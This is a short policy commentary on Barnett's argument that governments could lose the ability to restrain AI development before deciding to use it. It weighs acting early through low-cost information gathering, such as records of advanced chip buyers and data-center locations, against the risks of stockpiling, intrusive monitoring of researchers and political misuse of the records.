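Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. A government that refuses inspections today can accept them later. But he considers it almost impossible to reverse the spread of a cheaper training method among researchers, or to recall a model that millions of people have downloaded. Regaining control of widely scattered chips is difficult, but less so. Because nobody can be sure when it will be too late to restrain AI, he recommends acting early.

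Even a government that wants only to slow AI development, or to require certain safety techniques, needs to know who is training what. But preparations can backfire, since, as Barnett himself notes, a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips first. Limits on research would also be intrusive, because one way to enforce them is to track researchers and regularly interview them about their work.

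The case for acting now is therefore strongest for measures that gather information without restricting anyone, such as recording who buys advanced chips and where large data centers are. These records would cost little compared with a limit on training, and they would be very hard to reconstruct ten years later. They would also give each government a detailed map of its country's computing power, which it could use to pressure a company it disliked. Courts and legislatures would therefore need to control access to them.
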